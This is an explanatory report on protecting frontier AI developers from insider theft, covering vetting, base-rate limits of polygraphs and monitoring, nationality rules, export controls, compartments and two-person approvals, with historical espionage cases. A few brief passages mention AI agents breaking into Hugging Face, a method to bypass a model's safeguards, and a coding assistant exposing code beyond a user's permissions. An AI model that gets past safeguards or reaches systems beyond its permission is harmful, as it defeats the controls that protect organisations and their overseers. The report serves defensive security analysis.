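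A separate programme covers laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, which US law calls select agents. The FBI checks everyone with access against criminal, immigration and other databases, and repeats the check every three years. The law bars several groups, including felons, fugitives, users of illegal drugs and people whom a court has committed to a mental institution. It also bars citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. Since 2013, laboratories that hold the riskiest agents, such as anthrax and Ebola, have also had to assess each person's suitability themselves, before granting access and for as long as it lasts.

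| Scheme | Before access | During access |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial check | Criminal record and past jobs | Usually nothing |
| Security clearance | Questionnaire, investigation and a decision under 13 guidelines | Automated searches of criminal, financial and other records; a duty to report changes |
| Human Reliability Program | Q clearance, medical assessment and three other reviews | The same reviews every year; random drug and alcohol tests |
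| Riskiest pathogens | FBI database check and the laboratory's own assessment | FBI check every three years; staff report concerns about themselves and colleagues |

A one-time check can catch a planted insider whose cover story has gaps, but not someone who changes later. Martin and Mercer found that most known insiders turned after they joined. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a study of nuclear security, give the example of Leonid Smirnov, a trusted, longtime employee of a Russian plant who stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium from it in 1992. Continuous evaluation may catch such a change, but it costs far more, and employees have to accept that their employer will keep asking about their health, debts and friends.

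### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs passed a security check before he became the most damaging known spy at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He was a German physicist who joined the Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the following year. British scientists recruited him to their bomb project in 1941. MI5, the British security service, had a report from the Gestapo that he was a communist, but the Gestapo called many of its opponents communists. The project badly needed mathematical physicists, and officials accepted the risk. Fuchs contacted Soviet intelligence within months of starting work.

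Fuchs became a British subject in 1942 and moved to the United States with a British team at the end of 1943. American officials accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable instead of investigating him themselves. He worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 to June 1946 and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

Later checks also failed. After the war Fuchs took a senior job at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, where MI5 investigated him again. It read his letters in early 1947 and found nothing incriminating, but he seems to have been out of touch with his Soviet contacts then. Codebreakers identified him in 1949 from wartime Soviet messages. He confessed in January 1950 and received a 14-year prison sentence.

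Many refugees from Nazi Germany had been communists, and most of those who worked for the Allies did not spy on them. A rule against former communists would have stopped Fuchs, but it would also have excluded many loyal people, so MI5's decision to discount the report can be defended. The American decision to rely on Britain's vetting is harder to defend, because the Americans had more at stake at Los Alamos and did not know how weak the original check had been. AI developers also rely on another organisation's checks when they let a supplier vet 50,000 labellers.

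### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people fell ill and five died. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

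If Ivins was guilty, screening failed badly. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his sealed medical records for a federal court. It reported in 2011 that he had a long history of mental disturbance and that his records contained enough information to disqualify him from secret work. The Army could have seen those records but did not pursue them. The panel accepted the FBI's view that he was guilty.

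Bunn and Sagan also think the best evidence points to Ivins, and suggest that he may not have meant to kill anyone. On their account, he mainly wanted to revive interest in the threat of anthrax, which would have helped his research and his standing with colleagues. He had no sympathy for al-Qaeda, even though the letters suggested an Islamist sender. A check for loyalty to the United States or for links to terrorists would therefore have found nothing.

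But there are serious doubts about his guilt. Nobody has produced direct evidence that he made the powder or posted the letters. The FBI traced the spores to a flask in his charge, but more than 100 other people may have had access to it. In 2011 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the genetic evidence was consistent with that flask as the source but did not prove it. The committee also found that the spores' origin could not be established from scientific evidence alone. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the statistical basis of the FBI's genetic tests.

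The FBI had also spent years investigating the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, another former Army scientist. In 2008 the government agreed to pay him a settlement worth $5.8 million. If Ivins was innocent too, the case mainly shows the harm of false suspicion and offers little evidence about missed warnings.

A history of mental illness is a poor predictor of this kind of crime, because very few people who have one commit it. An employer that removes everyone who seeks treatment also discourages staff from seeking it. The clearance guidelines therefore bar officials from judging an applicant unfavourably solely for having had counselling.

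### Warnings that nobody passes on

Even a good programme depends on colleagues and managers to act on what they see. Bunn and Sagan describe the US Army's failure to stop Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Over several years he had defended suicide bombing to his peers and supervisors, and the FBI knew he had been writing to a suspected terrorist.

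Several ordinary organisational problems protected him. The procedure for removing an officer was slow and unpleasant, and the Army was short of psychiatrists. His supervisors wrote positive evaluations, and could avoid the problem because he was about to transfer to another base. Some officers worried that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. Each base kept its own detailed files on an officer, and the Army destroyed them when the officer moved on. Two offices of an FBI-run task force each thought the other was watching his messages, but neither was.

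An AI company could easily make some of the same mistakes. Suppose a manager thinks a brilliant researcher has become bitter and secretive. If she reports it, she may lose him in the middle of a training run and spend weeks with lawyers. She can get rid of the problem more easily by helping him move to another team. His next manager then sees good reviews and gives him access to new material.

Bunn and Sagan also criticise organisations that treat a background check as proof of loyalty. Managers of carefully chosen, elite staff stress how loyal they are, which is good for morale but makes betrayal by one of them seem unthinkable. Some insiders know the checks well enough to avoid them. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, searched its internal database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and avoided transfers that would have required a lie detector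 test.

Bunn and Sagan recommend some fairly cheap remedies for disgruntlement: complaint procedures that lead to visible action, praise for good work, and dealing with bullying managers. They cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, which found that 92% of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. Nobody knows how much disgruntlement contributes to theft for a foreign state, so the study is better evidence that these remedies would prevent revenge than that they would prevent espionage.

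### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A screening test can be fairly accurate and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, gives an example in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), after reviewing polygraph use at the Department of Energy's laboratories. The polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions.

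The example has 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The test has an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would score as more deceptive than a randomly chosen innocent employee 90% of the time. The employer chooses how strong a reaction counts as failing. Lowering that threshold catches more spies but also fails more innocent employees.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
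|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |

With the low threshold, the test flags eight of the ten spies (80%) and 1,598 of the 9,990 innocent employees (16%). A person who fails is five times as likely to be a spy as before the test, but is still almost certainly innocent because so few employees are spies.

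Raising the threshold clears most of the innocent people but misses eight of the ten spies. The test then classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but an employer that tested nobody and assumed everyone was innocent would be right about 99.9% of them.

To catch eight spies while wrongly flagging only eight innocent people, the test would need a false alarm rate of about 0.08%, roughly 200 times lower than in the example. The real polygraph is probably worse than the example assumes. The council found hardly any research on screening, and relied mostly on 57 studies in which people lied about a specific incident, typically a mock crime. A screening question such as "Did you ever reveal classified information?" is vaguer, and an honest employee may worry about the answer. There is some evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups react as liars do, so the test might flag innocent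 Chinese researchers more often than their colleagues. Spies can train to beat the test, and Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow inside the CIA, passed it.

The council thought polygraph screening probably deterred some people and prompted others to confess, because people believe the tests work. But it concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on it in screening employees. The Department of Energy later cut the number of employees in its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

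The arithmetic applies to any warning sign. In the sabotage study that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of the insiders had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. The study looked only at people who went on to attack, so it did not measure how many harmless employees cause the same worry. If 10% of them do, a company with ten saboteurs among 10,000 staff would have to look into about 1,000 innocent people to find the saboteurs. The company should still listen to the reports, since a conversation takes little time, but it should not fire people because of them.

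### The argument for limits by nationality

Developers could try to make the search easier by concentrating on people from particular countries. The argument for limiting access by nationality goes roughly as follows:

1. Some governments, above all China's, want frontier models and methods enough to use people inside the companies.
2. A government has more hold over its own citizens than over other people. It can threaten their relatives, punish them when they go home or appeal to their patriotism.
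3. Citizens of those countries are therefore more likely to become spies, and a company can't tell which of them will.
4. One theft could do more harm than the company would suffer by keeping all of them away from sensitive work.
5. Companies should therefore bar them from model weights and the most valuable methods.

Few dispute that China is interested in the technology, and its government can put pressure on people whose parents live there. That leverage depends on where an employee's family lives, not on the employee's nationality. A nationality rule could therefore exclude a Chinese engineer whose whole family has moved to California, yet admit an American-born colleague whom China could threaten through grandparents in Shanghai.

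Criminals can also threaten relatives at home. In 2004 a gang kidnapped the families of two managers at the Northern Bank in Belfast and made the managers help it steal £26 million. It took both families because neither manager could open the vault alone. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers as a willing participant, but he was acquitted. Checking the managers' nationality or character would not have helped.

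Many spies are citizens of the country they betray. Ames and Hanssen were American, as was Theodore Hall, a young physicist who gave Los Alamos secrets to the Soviet Union independently of Fuchs. Ahmad Abouammo, who spied on Twitter users for Saudi Arabia, was a US citizen, although the former colleague charged alongside him was a Saudi. Recent cases at AI companies provide some evidence that nationality matters, since Linwei Ding is a Chinese citizen and the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI is a Saudi. But frontier developers employ many foreigners, so a few foreign defendants would be unsurprising even if nationality made no difference. A court has also found too little evidence that Ding meant to help China's government.

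Even if citizens of one country are much more likely to spy, excluding them all is a crude way to screen staff. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 are citizens of a hostile country. Each of the 300 has a 1 in 100 chance of being a spy, ten times the chance for everyone else. Nobody knows the true figures, and these are chosen to favour exclusion. On average, there would be three spies among the 300 and 0.7 among the other 700.

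Barring the 300 would stop about 81% of the spies and exclude 30% of the innocent staff. Screening by nationality would catch about the same share of spies as the polygraph with a low threshold, but wrongly flag almost twice the share of innocent people. The hostile country could then recruit among the other 700, which would make the rule less effective over time. Someone who thinks that one theft would be a catastrophe might still accept excluding so many innocent staff, but should also worry about the 0.7 spies expected to remain, and want controls that apply to all employees.

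### Who would be excluded

Under a nationality rule, AI companies would lose many of their best researchers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. That figure overstates the likely loss, because it includes people who have since become citizens, Americans who studied abroad and many people from friendly countries. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* also cites a finding that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. These researchers work all over the world, so the share at American developers may be quite different.

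The first atomic bomb depended on foreigners too. Fuchs worked at Los Alamos under Hans Bethe, another refugee from Germany. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, while the United States was at war with Italy. A strict rule against foreign-born scientists would have excluded Fuchs, but it would also have excluded Bethe and Fermi.

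Excluded researchers can also take their skills to a rival. The Federation of American Scientists argues that when the US government refuses to fund researchers because of their foreign affiliations, a hostile country becomes more likely to acquire them and their ideas. The classic example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. American officials withdrew his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, then kept him in the country for five years. He left for China in 1955 and led the development of its ballistic missiles. This is one extreme case, but frontier AI also depends on a small number of unusually skilled people.

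US discrimination law restricts how a developer can screen staff on its own initiative. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act also protects refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents from employers who prefer citizens. Both laws make exceptions for certain federal security requirements, but not for precautions a company chooses to take itself. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the US Justice Department accused it of using export rules to justify demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents. A developer takes less legal risk by asking all candidates for the same job about ties to foreign governments than by rejecting everyone born in China.

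### What the China Initiative did to scientists

In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and trade-secret theft for China. Prosecutors soon turned to academics and accused many of them of hiding Chinese funding or jobs rather than of theft. They charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later.

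According to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026), the government charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges. The wider campaign, the Justice Department's China Initiative, had more success in court. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and found that nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. Some of the others were abroad, where American courts could not try them. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. It denied that prosecutors had been biased, but acknowledged that the programme had created a perception of bias.

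Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter before the initiative ended. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Xie's team also tracked scientists' moves through the addresses on published papers and found that more were returning to China.

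The survey does not show how much of this the initiative caused. Frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer, and there was no earlier survey for comparison. The pandemic had also increased hostility towards Asian Americans, and Chinese universities were offering better jobs. Moves to China were already rising before 2018, though they sped up afterwards. Still, the fear was widespread and extended far beyond the people prosecutors had charged. A developer that treats its Chinese staff as suspects could expect some of them to leave, and others to stop reporting odd approaches in case the report counted against them.

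Automated screening could cause the same problem again. C4ISRNET reports that the Pentagon will use AI to look for Chinese ties among the professors it funds. Academics and former intelligence officials warn that the software may get the timing or nature of research partnerships wrong. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that runs most US clearance investigations, said such tools should support human analysts, who can judge context and intent.

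### Deemed exports and the order to Anthropic

US export law already limits what foreign employees may see. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An employer may therefore need a licence before showing a Chinese engineer a controlled design in California. Permanent US residents do not count as foreign persons.

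On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied this idea to two whole AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the company confirmed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for all its customers.

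The reasons for the order were unclear. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, said officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. According to Bloomberg, the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. None of these concerns was about Anthropic's staff in particular.

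The order fitted the stated fear poorly, because it would have required a licence for a British researcher on a work visa but not for a Chinese citizen with permanent US residence. The Commerce Department normally uses such letters to restrict dealings with specific foreign parties, and another analysis in Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

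A second letter from Lutnick, dated 26 June, let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, "including deemed export". DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included looking for security risks and dealing with them.

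The withdrawal left the legal question open. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone use a model probably does not release the technology behind it, because the user sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code. The government could reply that access lets a rival copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. But export rules do not treat giving someone a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could reverse-engineer its source code.

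Employees who handle the weights, by contrast, have the technology itself, and the essay accepts that their access is probably a release. That matters only if the weights are on the government's control list, and in May 2025 the government rescinded a rule that would have added them. The legal argument for a nationality limit is therefore stronger for the few employees who could steal a model than for the many who only use it.

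### Vetting according to access

The government had offered a less drastic approach about a week before the letter. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days. These may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats and testing companies' defences. The memorandum does not define the vetting, require companies to accept it or distinguish between foreign and American staff.

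*AI Security Priorities* suggests that the government either extend security clearances to researchers in sensitive roles or run selected checks on them, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The experts behind it ranked better government vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness among their proposals. Selected checks could cover staff of any nationality, but clearances would bring back the nationality limit, because only US citizens can hold them, with rare exceptions.

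Just Security proposes matching each background check to the harm the person could do. For most employees, the company would check only immigration status and government sanctions lists. People who query unreleased models or test models for weapons-related abilities would answer questions about regular travel to certain countries, business ties there and contacts with those countries' officials. The few who could move raw model weights or disable safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, followed by continuous vetting.

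These checks would form part of a technology control plan, a written set of rules on who may see controlled material. Defence and chip companies already use such plans, and AI companies would have to adapt them. Under a conventional plan, a company records who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file, so an AI developer would also need to log employees' prompts and the model's responses.

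Vetting would not remove every restriction based on nationality. For some jobs, developers would still need a deemed-export licence for each foreign employee before that person could start the controlled work. The rules exempt citizens of partner countries from some licences, but have no comparable exemption for Chinese citizens. Separate rules on military technology are stricter, with a policy of refusing licences for Chinese citizens. Just Security therefore expects that developers may have to exclude Chinese citizens from some weapons-related tests, but not from frontier models in general.

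Testing fewer people also makes false alarms manageable. In a company of 5,000 people, a test that wrongly flagged 16% of innocent staff would produce about 800 false alarms. Among the 100 people who could copy the weights, it would produce about 16, few enough for an investigator to look into each one. If spies concentrate on those 100 jobs, a flag there is also more likely to be correct than one in the company as a whole.

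State law complicates screening. California requires employers that buy an investigative report on someone to disclose its nature and scope, get the person's written permission and let them request a copy. Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because companies should not show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation, or that Congress override the state's procedures for a few defined jobs.

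Either change would make mistakes harder to correct. A researcher who shares a name with a Chinese official could lose her job without learning why, and her employer would have no way to check. Federal agencies that refuse a clearance generally have to give reasons, as far as security allows, and let the person reply. Employees of AI companies would need a similar right of appeal to someone who can see the evidence. In the meantime, the company could move the researcher to less sensitive work on full pay, since most people whom screening flags will have done nothing wrong.

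## Dividing information and monitoring its use

Vetting will miss some people, so a developer also has to limit how much any one employee can take. It can compartmentalise information, so that each person can reach only the part their work needs, and monitor how people use what they reach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights, because a company can't keep ideas on a few guarded servers as it can its weights.

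### One training recipe at four levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company whose training team has found a recipe that needs far less computing than competitors' methods. A researcher on the separate team that chooses training data wants to know how the savings depend on the data mix. Without compartments, she asks on Slack, and a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL1, the company encrypts and logs such messages, but any employee can still open the recipe.

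| Level | What separates the teams | How the researcher gets her answer | Who can see the full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Managers' judgement and custom | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who shares a summary | The training team and anyone else with an explicit need |
| ISL3 | Named compartments, enforced by software | An authorised colleague writes a summary and sends it through a logged channel | People on the compartment's list |
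| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Two authorised people approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique mark | People on the list; administrators of other compartments have no key |
| ISL5 | Separate staff and buildings | Administrators pass on her request without seeing technical content, and two people deliver the summary on a portable drive | Staff who work only in that compartment, inside a secure site |

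The researcher always gets a summary at ISL2 and above. The levels differ in what else a spy could get by recruiting her or taking over her account, and in how much evidence the spy would leave.

At ISL3 each compartment's name is a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents. The software raises an alert when material first passes between two compartments, and someone who collects summaries from many teams leaves a visible pattern. At ISL4 a thief who controlled every server in the data team's compartment still could not decrypt the recipe. The operating system also tags any document the researcher bases on the summary and blocks her from saving it anywhere unapproved. At ISL5 she does not know who works on the recipe, so she can't ask them about it or tell a spy whom to approach.

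A summary can still reveal too much. For example, a good researcher who reads that the savings disappear when the training text contains duplicates may guess part of the recipe. Its writer therefore has to consider what readers already know.

The company also has to decide how to divide the information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, for example, separating new model designs from data processing, or general methods from those that could give a model dangerous abilities. Narrower compartments give more protection but make people request access more often.

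Some employees, including executives, security staff and the engineers who maintain shared computers, have to cross boundaries however the company divides its information. Internal AI tools may cross them too. A coding assistant that can read all the company's code might show an engineer material she doesn't have permission to open.

### How headcount affects the risk

Suppose everyone who knows a method has a 0.1% chance each year of being compromised, meaning that an adversary recruits, coerces or has planted them, and that each person's risk is independent. Nobody knows the true rate. The chance that all of *n* people stay loyal for a year is 0.999 to the power of *n*, which gives these results:

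| People with access | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

If a company of 1,000 people divides its methods equally among 20 compartments of 50 people, there is still a 63% chance each year that somebody in the company is compromised. But that person can leak only a twentieth of the methods. Each method has only about a 5% chance of leaking, because fewer people can leak it, so the company loses on average about 5% of its methods a year instead of 63%. Dividing work among suppliers in the earlier example did not reduce the average loss, because each piece of material was as likely to leak as before.

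The last column of the table shows the effect of a two-person rule for sensitive actions, such as copying model weights. With 50 people, the chance that an adversary has compromised two of them is about a fortieth of the chance that it has compromised one. The real protection may be better, since two compromised people may work for different governments and not know about each other. With 1,000 people the rule is much weaker, so the company should also limit how many people can approve an action.

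The rule protects files much better than ideas. Any of the 50 people can describe the recipe in conversation without anyone's approval, so the risk of the idea leaking is still 5%.

The second person must also understand what they are approving, and Microsoft's digital escorts often did not. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computers for the US National Security Agency (NSA), copied a huge number of secret files. The agency's director then announced a two-person rule for administrators. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had not applied two-person controls effectively in its data centres and machine rooms.

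### When an adversary recruits friends or teams

The figure of 0.12% holds only if recruiting one employee does not make it easier to recruit another. But people confide in friends and follow managers they admire. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, recruited a friend, his brother and his son. An adversary can also coerce two people at once, as the gang did at the Northern Bank.

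If each compromised employee among the 50 has a 10% chance of persuading one colleague to help, the chance that at least two are compromised rises from 0.12% to about 0.6%.

The effect is greater if an adversary recruits whole teams. Suppose the 50 people work in ten teams of five, and each team has a 0.1% yearly chance of turning together. Each person's own risk is still 0.1%. The chance that anyone is compromised falls from 5% to 1%, because there are ten independent risks instead of 50. But the chance that at least two people are compromised rises to 1%, more than eight times the original figure. If two members of the same team can approve an action, the two-person rule gives no protection in this case.

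A company can reduce this risk by having software choose the second approver at random. If a dishonest employee has one accomplice among 49 colleagues, there is about a 2% chance that the software picks the accomplice, and an honest approver may report a strange request. But an approver from another team may not know whether a request is reasonable, and explaining it may reveal part of the secret.

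### What each kind of monitoring is for

Monitoring can discourage theft, interrupt it or help investigators afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose benchmarks that add most of the stronger measures at ISL3 and ISL4.

| Measure | Purpose | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural monitoring | Notice unusual activity, such as opening files unrelated to one's job | ISL3; wider at ISL4 |
| Data-loss prevention | Stop sensitive files from going to unapproved places | ISL3; built into the operating system at ISL4 |
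| Traceable copies | Show whose copy leaked | Watermarks at ISL3; unique marks at ISL4 |
| Duty rotation and compulsory holidays | Let a replacement notice misuse | ISL4 |
| Exit checks | Find drives, papers or photographs leaving a secure area | ISL4 |

Behavioural monitoring software records what each person normally does, such as which files they open and when. It compares new activity with that record, and often with that of colleagues in similar jobs, then sends large differences to an investigator. At ISL4, a security team would combine this with building entry logs, travel, unusual meetings and the content of messages. In 2024, OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk programme manager who could use behaviour analytics and oversee data-loss prevention.

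A company can trace a leaked document to its source with a canary trap, in which each person or team gets a slightly different version, such as a training recipe with one setting changed. If a version turns up elsewhere, the company knows whose copy it was, though the holder may have been careless or had it stolen. The changed setting must be unimportant, or the change will harm the company's own research.

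Duty rotation comes from finance, where fraudsters often have to work constantly to keep a fraud hidden. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader whose secret bets cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion, took only four days off in 2007. Someone who copies a file doesn't have to keep covering it up, so rotation would probably catch fewer spies than fraudsters. Rotation also increases the number of people who know the secrets that go with a job.

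### False alarms and missed thefts

Like a polygraph, monitoring software produces false alarms because very few of the people it checks are spies, and it also checks them every day. If it flags each innocent employee on 0.1% of working days, a company with 1,000 employees will get about 250 false alarms a year, or roughly one each working day.

One of the better tests used real records from a company with about 5,500 employees. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), Ted Senator and colleagues tried to find simulated misconduct that a separate team had hidden in two months of data. Their software ranked user-days, each covering one person's activity on one day, by how suspicious they were. At best, the top 50 were 65 times as likely as the average user-day to contain the planted misconduct.

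That is impressive, but real theft is probably much rarer than the theft planted in the study. If one user-day in 10,000 involves theft, a 65-fold improvement means about one alarm in 150 is correct. An investigator who checked the 50 most suspicious user-days would usually find no theft. The result also depends on the simulated insiders behaving like real ones.

Companies publish almost nothing about how many real insiders their systems catch. Google's monitoring missed Linwei Ding's early uploads, but the company found them once it had a reason to search his history. Logs also helped in 2017, after the NSA contractor Reality Winner sent a secret report to a news website. An audit showed that six people had printed the report, and that she was the only one of them who had emailed the website from a work computer. These cases suggest that logs are more useful for investigating a specific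 suspicion than for alerting a company that something is wrong.

AI may reduce the work of sorting through alarms. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that AI now assesses almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a human does. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports a false positive rate of 0.81% in an exercise to find flaws in the company's software, after its agents had tried to reproduce each flaw. That figure is little evidence of how well AI would monitor staff, because an engineer can confirm a software flaw by triggering it, and no equivalent test shows whether a colleague is a spy.

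### OpenAI before 2025

In early 2023, an outsider took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI's Slack channels but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its AI, according to *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too*, a New York Times report published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Executives told the staff that April and informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

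The intruder was an outsider, but any employee could have read the stolen discussions because the channels were open to the whole company. Even the informal rules of ISL2 would have kept detailed discussion of a model's design within the teams that needed it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board after the intrusion was titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", The Indian Express reported. In it, he argued that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other adversaries. OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the incident and told the board before he joined, and that it disagreed with his account of its security. It also denied dismissing him for raising these concerns.

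Other employees worried because OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared store, or "monorepo". Anybody with access could see the workings of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. Five people described this arrangement to Reuters. The code was so complicated that it may have put off some thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled stores, and that the monorepo contains neither the model weights nor critical details of the models. In July 2026, three outside researchers broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them and said it had acted to make similar attacks less likely.

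OpenAI already had stricter rules for unreleased weights. By 2024, more than one person had to approve a request for access to them, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. This is weaker than requiring the same approval for each use, because someone who already has access may be able to act alone.

### The restrictions of 2025 and the engineers of 2026

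In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its controls. Under a system called "tenting", which OpenAI had used for its reasoning model o1, only people formally admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI had also introduced fingerprint scans for some laboratories, cut some systems off from outside networks and blocked unapproved internet connections, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

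The changes reportedly sped up after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to copy its models. Tenting would not stop distillation, because any customer can collect a model's answers, but it would help against an employee who knew how OpenAI had trained the model. OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

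OpenAI's compartments seem to have been too crude at first. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, adding that OpenAI later began giving more people access to the specific things they needed. This resembles the move from ISL2 to ISL3, where a company has to define its compartments precisely enough for software to enforce them.

Accounts differ about the engineers OpenAI moved to security work in August 2026. Reuters' source called them production engineers and said the executive Thibault Sottiaux had reassigned them. India TV's *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* calls them product engineers, and TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* says a quarter of the developers set aside some time. OpenAI describes what is probably the same effort as a "sprint" that involved more than 250 people and took priority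 over everything except critical business operations. Participants closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

The sprint mainly looked for software flaws, and came after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Fixing them makes it harder for employees to exceed their permissions, but does not decide what those permissions should be. Brockman does list "least privilege", meaning that people and programs get only the access they need, among the company's aims. OpenAI has not said how many employees can now see a typical secret method, so outsiders cannot tell whether the number is closer to the 50 or the 1,000 in the earlier example.

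### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project to build the first atomic bombs, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". He wanted each person to know everything their job required and nothing else. Most of the tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, did not know they were helping to make a bomb.

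This secrecy created a danger at Oak Ridge. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in a 1975 lecture that workers there were storing uranium without knowing that too much in one place could start a nuclear reaction. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the physics. By his account, the plant's engineers could make it safe only once they knew what they were handling.

Feynman also ran a group at Los Alamos that did calculations on punched-card machines. He said its members solved three problems in nine months while they didn't know the purpose of the work, and nine in three months after he got permission to tell them. Some of the improvement may have come from better methods or from Feynman's management.

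Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted on a more open system. Despite Groves's misgivings, scientists from different groups met every week to discuss problems across the laboratory. The Army kept them behind a fence and read their mail. Los Alamos therefore combined the isolation of ISL5 with sharing more typical of ISL2. An AI developer in San Francisco that shares information freely lacks that isolation.

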